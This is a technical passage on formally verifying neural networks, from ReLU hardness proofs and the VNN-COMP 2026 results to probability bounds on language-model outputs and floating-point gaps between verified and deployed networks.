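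The inputs of a network can also be fractions, which would spoil the translation. If every input is 1/2, every clause gets the value 1, even in a formula that contradicts itself. The network therefore needs an extra part for each input x that detects fractions. Katz and colleagues included one, but Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found that it let fractions through. They replaced it with

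z = ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2,

which is zero only if x is 0 or 1.

The specification to verify is that the network never satisfies all the clauses while every z is zero. It is true exactly when the formula has no solution. A fast verifier that is both sound and complete would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which no known algorithm does. The networks can be small and shallow. Sälzer and Lange fit the construction into one hidden layer, with two ReLU units for each variable and one for each clause, so a formula with 100 variables and 500 clauses needs only 700 units.

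ReLU units make verification difficult. Bollig notes that if every unit simply passed on its weighted sum, the problem would be linear programming, which computers solve efficiently. Sälzer and Lange prove that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU units has a fixed limit, however many linear units the network has.

Anyone can confirm a violation by running the network on the input that causes it, but a proof that no violation exists may have to be very long. Most complexity theorists believe that some unsatisfiable formulas have no short proof in any proof system. If so, some safe networks also have no short proof of safety, and even an AI that is very good at finding proofs could not produce one.

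*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that some of these hard cases remain when a little random noise is added to the weights. This matters because training is unlikely to produce weights of exactly 1/2. The proof uses formulas in which either some choice of values satisfies every clause or every choice leaves at least a tenth of them unsatisfied. The gap between these two cases grows with the number of clauses, so noise with a standard deviation of 1/2048 in every weight almost never hides it. If randomised algorithms cannot solve all NP problems quickly, no sound and complete verifier is fast on average for every network with such noise.

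Soltanalian's result concerns networks designed to be hard to verify, not typical trained ones. Even these hard networks can be manageable at moderate sizes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four tools in this annual competition solved all 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables.

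### Intervals and linear bounds

Verifiers calculate with whole ranges of inputs instead of single ones. Consider a network with one input and two ReLU units,

y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, works out a range for each step. The value of x + 1 is between 0 and 2, and so is ReLU(x + 1). The value of ReLU(x) is between 0 and 1. The difference is therefore between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

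These bounds are sound but loose. ReLU(x + 1) reaches 2 only when x is 1, and then ReLU(x) is 1 and not 0. Interval arithmetic ignores the fact that both units depend on the same x. We can do better by splitting the range at x = 0 and keeping the expressions in x:

- If x is between −1 and 0, then y = (x + 1) − 0 = x + 1, which is between 0 and 1.
- If x is between 0 and 1, then y = (x + 1) − x = 1.

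The true range is therefore [0, 1]. Splitting without the expressions would not have found this range, because intervals on the right half alone still give [1, 2] − [0, 1] = [0, 2].

A verifier can often keep linear expressions without splitting. ReLU(x) is not linear between −1 and 1, but it lies between two straight lines. It is never above (x + 1)/2, the line that joins its two endpoints, and never below αx, for any slope α from 0 to 1. Since ReLU(x + 1) equals x + 1 throughout the range, this gives

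(x + 1)/2 ≤ y ≤ (x + 1) − αx.

The left side is never below 0. The right side can reach 2 if α is 0, but is always 1 if α is 1. With a good choice of slope, the verifier finds the true range in one pass.

Linear bound propagation applies this idea to every layer of a network. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines it with a search for the best slopes. The calculations mostly multiply large tables of numbers, which graphics processors do well, so the method can handle networks with millions of weights. But each pair of lines leaves a gap around the true function, and the gaps can add up over many units and layers until the bounds are useless.

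### Branch and bound

The bounds are too loose even for some networks with two units. Suppose we want to prove that

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1/2)

never exceeds 0.6 for x between −1 and 1. The true maximum is 0.5, but both units can be active or inactive in this range, and the best linear bound is 0.75. The verifier cannot yet prove the property, so it splits the problem at x = 0. If x is at most 0, both units are inactive and y is 0. If x is at least 0, then ReLU(x) is just x, and the best linear bound on y falls to 0.5. Both cases satisfy the property, so the proof is finished.

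This method is called branch and bound. A unit is undetermined if its bounds allow it to be either active or inactive. The verifier picks an undetermined unit, treats its two states as separate cases and recalculates the bounds in each. It sets aside the cases in which the bounds prove the property and splits the others again. Every split tightens the bounds on other units, so one split often determines many units.

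With k undetermined units, there can be 2^k cases. Thirty units give about a billion, and 300 give about 2 × 10^90. In the example above, two units could have produced four cases, but the verifier needed only two. Such a reduction isn't guaranteed in general. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes developers' choice between a complete verifier, which takes exponential time in the worst case, and an incomplete one, which computes its bounds in polynomial time but sometimes reaches no answer. Smooth functions such as GELU, which many modern networks use in place of ReLU, make the problem at least as hard.

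### A collision-avoidance system with five inputs

The ACAS Xu system advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its developers originally stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft hardware had enough memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks that could replace the table and take up less than three megabytes in total. Each network has 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 parameters (weights and constants). Its five inputs are the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

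Because the networks have only five inputs, a property can cover a whole range of encounters. For example, Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never choose "clear of conflict" in a specified range of situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Developers had previously tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters.

One of the properties limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Proving it for 41 networks took more than four and a half days of computing and about 1.5 million splits, which is still a tiny fraction of 2^300. The program ran out of time on the other four networks. Katz and colleagues often found that after they split about a tenth of the units, the bounds determined the rest.

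The researchers also found violations. One network could give advice that broke a rule for aircraft with a large vertical separation. This confirmed a fault seen in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. In 35 networks, the advice "clear of conflict" could get the worst score even when the other aircraft was distant and slow. The researchers decided that this was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so they left these networks unchanged.

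Verifiers have improved much since then. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 questions about ACAS Xu within the limit of 116 seconds each, including the five on which the 2017 program had run out of time. However, these proofs cover only the advice at a single moment. Whether the aircraft avoid each other also depends on how they move and respond, which Katz and colleagues left to later work.

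### The 2026 competition

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition. Its main track had 3,373 instances, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 instances, or 94 per cent, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, a new tool that two researchers built in two months using the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108 and gave no wrong answers.

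The figure of 94 per cent depends heavily on the mix of instances. Almost a third of them concern small sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved every one. Without these, its success rate is 91 per cent. The figure would be higher if the people who proposed some of the image benchmarks had not removed the instances that a simple method could already prove. The results for separate groups of networks are more informative. The last column shows how many instances α,β-CROWN solved.

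| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | What the property covers | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Ranges of encounters | 186 of 186 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | The whole input square | 32 of 32 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to one picture | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Changes to one picture | 160 of 200 |
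| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Changes of 1/255 to one picture | 123 of 200 |

The vision transformers are among the smallest image networks in the competition, but they are also among the hardest to verify. Transformers, which are the basis of language models too, multiply computed values by one another, and this is harder to bound than a ReLU. Of the two in the competition, one has two layers and the other has three. Their designers kept them shallow and narrow so that verifiers would have a chance of succeeding. The two networks classify about 60 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly.

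Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. This may be a real advance, but the benchmark could not reliably reveal false proofs because its designers had removed almost every instance with a known counterexample. A faulty tool that declared every instance safe would also get a perfect score. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. These included claims of a violation without a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 wrong answers, partly because a last-minute bug damaged its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, and α,β-CROWN had one. Even if a method is sound in theory, bugs in its implementation can produce wrong answers. One tool, SobolBox, is unsound by design, since it declares some properties true after sampling the network and searching for its extreme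 outputs.

The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. They catch a false proof when another tool finds a valid counterexample, but can miss it otherwise. Two benchmarks help with this. One consists of the 3-SAT networks, whose answers are known by construction, and the other contains counterexamples deliberately hidden from the usual search methods. In the long term, the organisers aim to require a proof with every claim that a property holds. A small checker could then test each proof, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose for programs.

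### What a small change to one picture covers

Most of the image properties in the competition concern tiny changes to one picture, which is why a verifier can handle a network with 138 million parameters. Across such a small range of inputs, most units stay in the same state, so few are undetermined and the network is almost linear.

But such a region contains only a tiny fraction of the network's possible inputs. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, making 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255. If each number can move by up to two steps in either direction, there are at most 5^3072 pictures around a given one, or about 10^2147. There are 256^3072 possible pictures, or about 10^7398. Proofs for 10,000 photographs would therefore cover at most about one possible picture in 10^5247.

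Most possible pictures look like random noise that no camera is likely to capture, but even a new photograph of a dog will almost never be within two brightness steps of an old one. Results on test pictures therefore support only a statistical estimate for new ones. If a verifier certifies 66 per cent of 10,000 test pictures, the rate for new pictures from the same source is probably within about one percentage point of that.

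A user could also run the verifier on each new picture. A proof would then show that small changes to the picture do not alter the label, but the label could still be wrong. For example, the network could label a lorry as a ship in the original picture and in every slightly altered version.

Some properties in the competition cover far more. One benchmark tests controllers for systems with two to six state variables, such as positions and speeds. Its properties must hold throughout a bounded state space. One property is that a system in the safe set never leaves it, which makes the safe set the same kind of closed set used to prove that a small Turing machine never halts. Three tools solved all 12 instances, with networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

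### Networks trained to be verifiable

Developers can make a network easier to verify by changing how they train it. Ordinary training adjusts the weights so that the network gives the right label for each training picture. Certified training also calculates bounds on the network's outputs for a small region around each picture, and adjusts the weights so that the right label scores highest even in the worst case the bounds allow.

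The training method also affects which verifier works. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for certified training, compares verifiers on networks trained for changes of 2/255 to CIFAR-10 pictures. For a network trained with plain intervals, interval arithmetic certifies 54.22 per cent of the test pictures, and a complete verifier raises this only to 55.99 per cent. For a network trained with the STAPS method, intervals certify 0.72 per cent, a linear method 30.92 per cent, and the complete verifier 64.21 per cent. The STAPS network also labels more pictures correctly, 77.05 per cent compared with 67.49. A developer with a stronger verifier can therefore use a training method that restricts the network less.

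The 2026 competition took its hardest certified-training instances from six networks trained with a newer method. On CIFAR-10 with changes of 2/255, one of them labels 83.54 per cent of the test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 66.04 per cent. Training for a stronger guarantee lowers both figures. A network with the same design, trained for changes of 8/255, labels 57.19 per cent of the pictures correctly, and the verifier certified 35.49 per cent.

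Even these networks are not always easy to verify. Across the six, 2,994 of 60,000 tasks were unfinished after 1,000 seconds, and such gaps can make it impossible to tell which network is better. A wider version of the 2/255 network is more accurate, at 85.37 per cent, but α,β-CROWN certified only 60.28 per cent of its pictures and ran out of time on 14.33 per cent. Its true figure could therefore be anywhere from 60.28 to 74.61 per cent, and the narrower network's is between 66.04 and 72.62 per cent. When the organisers selected 60 instances from the six networks, favouring hard ones, the best tool solved 38.

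### Inputs and structure

Parameter count is a poor guide to whether a verifier will succeed. One verifier settled every question about lattice networks with 67 million parameters, but failed on many questions about transformers a thousandth of that size. The lattice networks have a special structure with many zero weights, and only two inputs.

A ReLU network divides its input space into pieces and is linear on each one. The maximum number of pieces depends partly on the number of inputs. One hidden layer of 100 ReLU units can divide a two-dimensional space into at most 5,051 pieces, and a five-dimensional space into at most about 79 million. With 100 or more inputs, every combination of active and inactive units is possible, which gives up to 2^100 pieces, or about 10^30.

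More layers multiply the pieces further. With d inputs, ℓ layers and n units in each hidden layer, the number of pieces grows at most in proportion to n^((ℓ−1)d). *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that going through the pieces one by one is essentially the best general method, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. A better algorithm could still help with particular networks, as branch and bound does, but under this assumption no algorithm can remove the dependence on the number of inputs for every network.

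Two networks can also compute exactly the same function and differ in how hard they are to verify. Suppose a unit always passes on a positive value t. A programmer can replace it with

c + ReLU(t − c) − ReLU(c − t),

which equals t for any constant c. If t can be above or below c, the verifier now has two undetermined units where it had none. A tool called ReluSplitter makes networks harder in a similar way, by turning units with a fixed state into undetermined ones without changing the network's output. On a benchmark of 120 original and altered instances, the two best verifiers in the competition solved all of them, but another, Bright, solved only 82. Developers who want a proof therefore have to plan for it when they choose the inputs, structure and training of a network, because showing later that it behaves well on every input may take far longer than training it did.

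## What can be proved about a language model?

Verifiers for image classifiers start from a region of similar pictures. Text has no such regions because tokens are discrete. The network converts each token into a list of numbers, and a verifier can calculate bounds on the network's output for a small region around those numbers, but almost no point in that region corresponds to actual text. Swapping whole tokens doesn't help much either, since changing "now" to "not" can reverse a prompt's meaning and therefore change the right answer.

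The output is harder to verify, because the network runs once for every token and each run depends on the random draws before it. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing verifiers cannot handle this combination. Harm also has no exact definition, so a proof has to use a substitute that a program can check.

### Whether any text triggers a given output

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether any text makes a given transformer return a particular output. The paper covers encoders, which read a text and accept or reject it without writing anything. Most verification tasks are at least this hard. For example, to prove that a filter never accepts a message containing a certain link, a verifier has to show that there is no message that contains the link and that the filter accepts.

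Whether an algorithm can always answer the question depends on the length of the text and the precision of the arithmetic:

| Length of the text | Precision | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Exact numbers | No |
| Unlimited | Number of bits grows with the logarithm of the length | No |
| Unlimited | Fixed number of bits | Yes, but in exponential time or worse |
| Limited | Any computable arithmetic | Yes, but at least NP-hard |

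The two negative results rely on an idealised form of attention, the step in which each position in a text gathers information from other positions. These encoders attend only to the positions with the highest score, whereas real models usually spread their attention over many positions. The proof uses a tiling puzzle that no algorithm can always solve. A text lists the tiles row by row, and the encoder accepts it only if neighbouring tiles match. To find a tile's neighbour in another row, the encoder calculates with position numbers, which grow with the text. These numbers need only a few dozen bits for a million tokens, so slowly growing precision is enough. With a fixed number of bits, the position numbers eventually repeat and the construction fails.

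Real models use numbers of fixed size and have a maximum text length, so the question is decidable for them, but answering it can take too much computation. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) prove that, for their class of fixed-precision transformers, both this question and checking whether two transformers accept the same texts are EXPSPACE-complete, so the hardest cases need exponential memory. This rules out a fast algorithm for either problem, whereas the NP-completeness of ReLU verification leaves open whether one exists.

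This is because a small transformer can describe a very complicated set of texts. For some sets, the smallest equivalent finite-state machine is doubly exponentially larger than the transformer. If the growth were exactly 2^(2^n), a transformer of size 10 would need a machine with about 10^308 states. Translating such a transformer into a finite-state machine and running a model checker on it would therefore be infeasible.

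Particular transformers can still be easy to verify. Bollig's *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* describes a two-layer transformer that recognises correctly nested brackets. The transformer checks that no prefix of the string has more closing brackets than opening ones, and that the whole string has equal numbers of both. These conditions hold exactly when the brackets are correctly nested, so a short proof covers strings of every length.

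Language models also write text, which makes them more powerful than encoders. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), idealised transformers that can write unlimited intermediate text can simulate any Turing machine by recording its state and tape in the text, so Rice's theorem applies to them. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a result that models can solve exactly the problems ordinary computers solve in polynomial time if their precision grows with the logarithm of the input length and their number of intermediate steps is polynomial in that length. Limiting the output therefore makes questions about one prompt decidable, but a verifier for all such models would still have to handle almost any practical computation.

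### Bounding the probability of a bad answer

Verifying a model's answers to one prompt is much easier than verifying its answers to every prompt. BEAVER, which Wadhwa and colleagues released in December 2025 and revised in 2026, takes a model, a prompt and a program that checks whether a finished answer satisfies a given property. It then calculates bounds on the probability that the model's answer will satisfy that property.

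The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the first token has probability 0.5 and the second has probability 0.4 after it, the model starts its answer with this pair with probability 0.2. BEAVER records these probabilities in a tree that starts from an empty answer and adds a token at each branch. Each branch ends in a finished answer that satisfies the property, a finished answer that violates it, or an unresolved answer. These endpoints form the frontier, and their probabilities always add up to 1.

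Suppose BEAVER has found a safe answer with a probability of 0.6 and a violating one with a probability of 0.3. The unresolved branches have the remaining 0.1. The probability of a safe answer is at least 0.6, and it would be 0.7 if everything unresolved turned out to be safe, so

0.6 ≤ P(safe) ≤ 0.7.

If BEAVER then finds another violating answer whose probability is 0.04, the upper bound falls to 0.66. The bounds are valid after every step, so a user can stop at any time.

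At each step, BEAVER picks the most probable unresolved branch. If the branch is a finished answer, the checking program judges it. Otherwise, BEAVER runs the network once to get the probability of every possible next token. In an example from Wadhwa and colleagues, a toy model receives a request to list some files and answers with a computer command. The checking program rejects any answer that contains "rm", which deletes files, or either of two other forbidden strings. BEAVER stops when no unresolved branch has a probability above 0.08. By then it has run the network eight times and found three acceptable commands, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.18 and 0.10, and one that deletes a folder, with a probability of 0.09. The probability of an acceptable answer is therefore at least 0.30 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.58 and at most 1 − 0.09 = 0.91.

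An answer is never more probable than its beginning, so any method that explores the tree one run at a time must expand every unfinished answer whose probability exceeds the chosen tolerance. BEAVER expands only these, so no such method can reach the same tolerance with fewer runs. Modern vocabularies have around 150,000 tokens, and BEAVER saves memory by dropping the least likely ones. The bounds remain sound because it adds the dropped tokens' probability to the upper bound, as if they all led to safe answers.

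### Short answers and open prompts

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, using 300 prompts per task. In one task, the models completed a list of email addresses in up to 16 tokens and could leak real ones. In the other two, they could write insecure code or toxic text in answers of up to 32 tokens. Every prompt included instructions meant to provoke a violation. A prompt was "safe" if BEAVER proved that the answer satisfies the property with a probability of at least 0.9, "risky" if it proved that the probability is lower, and "open" if it proved neither.

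| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Toxic text: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Each prompt took about two minutes on these two tasks, with 32 prompts running at once, and 3.5 seconds on the email task. This is an advance, since the bounds are sound for models far larger than any in the verification competition. But BEAVER left 120 to 161 of the 300 code prompts open, and even a "safe" prompt may produce a violation one time in ten. That would be unacceptable for an agent that can delete files. To prove that violations occur less than once in a million answers, BEAVER would have to resolve all but a millionth of the probability. For Qwen3-4B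 on the code task, it left about a quarter unresolved on average. Making the tolerance ten times finer reduced this to 15 per cent and the number of open prompts from 143 to 99, but required more than five times as many runs of the network.

Longer answers are much harder. Suppose a model always has two equally likely next tokens. After ten tokens, every possible text has a probability below 0.001, the tolerance in the code and toxicity tests. BEAVER would stop there before resolving any answer, leaving its bounds at 0 and 1. Resolving every 32-token answer would take about 4.3 billion runs. Real models are usually more predictable, but they also write much longer answers. The tests treated any answer that reached the 32-token limit as finished, so they do not cover harm that begins after it.

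Good behaviour can be especially hard to prove. Reasoning models write a chain of reasoning before they answer. BEAVER can bound the answer only after a given chain, so Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the chains. On the toxicity task, one model decided to refuse in 301 of 500 chains. BEAVER proved only one of the 301 resulting answers safe, and it proved nine risky. A refusal can take many wordings, and each may be too improbable for BEAVER to examine.

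Other methods search in a different order. A verifier can draw random answers and add up the probabilities of the different ones it finds, but it wastes time drawing the most likely answers repeatedly. Within the same limit on runs, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many toxicity prompts risky as random sampling did. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses signals inside the network to search the branches most likely to be harmful first. This can reveal extremely rare harm, but it gives only a lower bound on the probability of harm, so it can never prove that a prompt is safe.

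BEAVER's bounds apply to one prompt at a time. To generalise, Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts at random from a larger set (10,000 prompts for the email task). They concluded with 95 per cent confidence that at least 42 per cent of that set was risky for every model. This conclusion is statistical and covers only that set, so a new prompt from a user needs its own proof.

The bounds also depend on the checking program and on the probabilities that the computer returns. In the email task, the program searches for 3,294 known addresses, so it would miss one that the model wrote as "jane at example dot com". Wadhwa and colleagues found that the probabilities could vary slightly from run to run.

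### Proofs based on how a network works

BEAVER has to run the network for every branch it expands. An analyst who knows how the network produces its answers may be able to cover many inputs with one argument. Gross and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small one-layer transformers to return the largest of several numbers and proved lower bounds on how often the transformers were right.

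Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy but makes the longest proof. If each input is four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64^4 inputs, or about 16.8 million. If an analyst finds that the network gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies that number to the output, a proof can instead compare the 2,016 possible pairs of different numbers to show that the larger one always gets more attention. But the smaller numbers still get some attention, and the proof has to assume that this reduces accuracy as much as possible. The proved accuracy may therefore be well below the true accuracy.

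Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that a better understanding of the network makes proofs shorter. Short proofs gave tight bounds only when the explanation behind them was faithful to the network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats the method as a way to test explanations of networks. Researchers turn an explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed accuracy, then measure how high the guarantee is and how much computing it takes.

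The main obstacle is small errors with no pattern. Suppose an explanation is off by 0.001 in each of 1,000 places. If the errors have random signs, they mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.03. But without information about their signs, a proof has to allow for a total of 1, and the problem grows as errors pass from one step to the next. A later project listed by MATS, a research training programme, studied networks that learn operations such as adding hours on a clock. These networks have a single hidden layer, so they are still much simpler than a language model.

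### Estimates without samples

An estimate can assume that such errors mostly cancel, but a proof cannot. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* sets out a plan to estimate a network's behaviour from its structure instead of from test runs. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. About three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities, which multiply to 10^-18. Observing the catastrophe itself would take around 10^18 samples.

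The estimate's accuracy depends on the three events being independent. If they always happen together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. The center, known as ARC, thinks that any such failure of independence has a structural cause, and that an algorithm could correct the estimate given a description of that cause. The description might be as large as the network and unreadable to people.

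ARC's method already works for some networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start with the average and spread of the inputs and calculate how each layer changes them. They also track correlations between neurons, along with more complicated statistics. For networks with 256 neurons in each layer, the method was around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when there were four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

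The method was especially good at estimating rare events. Using about as much computing as 5,695 samples need, it had a typical error of under 30 per cent for events with a probability of around one in 570,000. That many samples would usually miss such an event. But Wu and colleagues prove their guarantees only for an average over random weights in very wide networks. Training gives the weights a structure that the method does not yet account for, and this can make its estimates wrong.

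ARC's trained test cases show how far there is to go. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. One has 10 parameters and finds the position of the smaller of two numbers. If we plot the two numbers as a point on a plane, the correct answer changes at the diagonal where they are equal. ARC used the weights to show that the model's answer changes along a line very close to this diagonal. The model is wrong only in the thin wedges between the two lines, which make up about

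1 / (2π × 2^11) ≈ 1 / 13,000

of the plane around the origin. This is very close to the error rate in tests.

The largest model that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC has also put a lot of work into a 432-parameter model that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. The researchers worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons do, but most of the other 11 have many more connections. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate this model's accuracy from its structure as efficiently as sampling does. The smallest language model in the BEAVER tests has about nine million times as many parameters as this 432-parameter model.

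Studying a network's finished weights may not be enough to explain it, even with much better methods. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* notes that most cryptographers think any program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. No practical analysis of the weights could explain a network scrambled in this way. ARC therefore wants to watch training and record structure as it forms, which might help developers who train their own models, but not a buyer who receives only the weights.

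*Returning to ARC*, by the organisation's executive director, gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. As an example of current limits, it notes that anyone can give GPT-5.6 a set of random maths problems and count how many it solves, but nobody can predict that number from how the model works.

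## Does the deployed network compute what was verified?

α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, proves properties of a theoretical network, which calculates with exact real numbers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, lists NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the tools that make the same assumption. The deployed network has to round almost every result. The errors are usually tiny, but a network picks a label or a token by comparing scores, and a tiny error can change which score is highest. A property can therefore be true of the theoretical network and false of the network that actually runs.

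### Rounding and the order of additions

Neural networks usually run in floating-point arithmetic, which stores each value as a fixed number of digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives a decimal example with three digits. The exact sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but the format rounds it to 1,250.

Single precision, a common 32-bit format, keeps 24 binary digits. It can store every whole number up to 2^24, or 16,777,216, but just above that it can store only even ones. The sum 2^24 + 1 lies halfway between two numbers that fit, and the standard rule rounds it down to 2^24. In single precision, therefore,

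(2^24 + 1) − 2^24 = 0, but (2^24 − 2^24) + 1 = 1.

Double precision keeps 53 binary digits and gives 1 in both orders. Language models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight binary digits, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256.

The order of additions can therefore change a total. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results, all within 10^-16 of the true sum, which is zero.

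There is a limit to how wrong a sum can be. *TAO* (2025), a paper on checking neural network computations, derives it from the largest relative error u of a single addition. For a sum of n numbers,

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ γ × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|), where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u).

In single precision u is 2^-24, so γ is about 0.00024 for a sum of 4,096 numbers. The limit depends on the sizes of the numbers and not on their total, so the error can be as large as the answer if large positive and negative numbers cancel, as in the example with 2^24. The formula also requires (n − 1)u to be less than 1. If a program kept its running total in bfloat16, where u is 1/256, the formula would give no limit for sums of more than 256 numbers.

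### Why the order changes

Language models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which have many cores working at once. To add 100 numbers, a GPU can give 20 to each of five cores and then add the five subtotals. The result may differ slightly from adding the numbers one by one.

Servers combine requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the size of the batch affects the order of additions. A large batch contains enough sums for each core to compute whole ones. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores. The result for one user's prompt can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

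Some GPU operations add the cores' results as they arrive, in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab argues that language models almost never use such operations when they produce text, although they are a common explanation for varying results. Its researchers multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time. But when they multiplied one row on its own and then as part of a table with 2,048 rows, the results for that row differed by up to 1,669. The example was extreme because it involved products as large as a million that mostly cancelled.

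Such a server is deterministic because the same batch always produces the same outputs. But the outputs look random to users, who control only their own requests and not the rest of the batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that the variation can be explained without a random number generator in the GPU.

The type and number of GPUs and the software version can also change the order of calculations. Some models send each token to only a few of their many sub-networks, and according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), a tiny numerical difference can change which ones a token goes to. An exhaustive analysis of what one user receives would have to cover all these variations as well as every prompt.

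### Theoretical and deployed verification

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, who treat number format, operation order, software and hardware as one variable, the environment e, separate two verification problems. The theoretical problem is the usual one, about f(x) in exact arithmetic. In the deployed problem, a verifier must prove that

for every x and every possible environment e, if x satisfies the precondition, then f(x, e) satisfies the postcondition.

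If an operator uses only twelve configurations and each has a fixed order of operations, someone could verify the network separately for each configuration. If the order can change from run to run, the proof has to cover every order that might occur.

Verifiers also round in their own calculations, and careful ones allow for this. They round the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up, so the interval always contains the exact answer. But it may not contain the deployed network's answer. Suppose a network calculates 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 in single precision from left to right, so that it returns 0. A verifier that uses the same format and order gets

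[2^24, 2^24 + 2] after the addition, and [0, 2] after the subtraction.

This interval contains both the exact answer, 1, and the deployed answer, 0. A verifier that subtracts first gets 2^24 − 2^24 = 0 and then 0 + 1 = 1, with no rounding. Its interval is [1, 1], so it would conclude that the output is always above 0.5, which is true of the theoretical network but not of the deployed one. A verifier that used double precision would make the same mistake in either order.

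Intervals are safe when the verifier uses the same number format and order of operations as the deployed network, because each interval then contains the rounded result of the corresponding step. When the order is unknown, trying every possibility soon becomes infeasible, since there are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers two at a time. A general error limit like the one in *TAO* covers every order, but it may be too loose to prove anything useful.

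Szász and colleagues tested this weakness with networks designed to behave differently in different environments. Every verifier they tried missed at least one such network. One network was 98.11 per cent accurate in one precision and 0.11 per cent accurate in another. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, but a company that buys a network from a supplier it does not trust cannot rule one out with a proof about exact arithmetic.

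Murray's experiments show how much the supplier's intentions matter. Murray used a formally verified program to certify that no change smaller than a given size would alter a picture's label. For three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for changes between about 4 × 10^-8 and 2 × 10^-6, whereas people normally certify against changes of 0.14 to 0.3. At those larger sizes, a search around every certified test picture found no false certificates. Murray then altered the weights to make rounding errors much larger. One altered network labelled 98.33 per cent of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 98.40 per cent for the original. The program certified 9,549 of 10,000 pictures, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For an altered network that classifies photographs, at least 370 certificates, or 7.9 per cent, were false.

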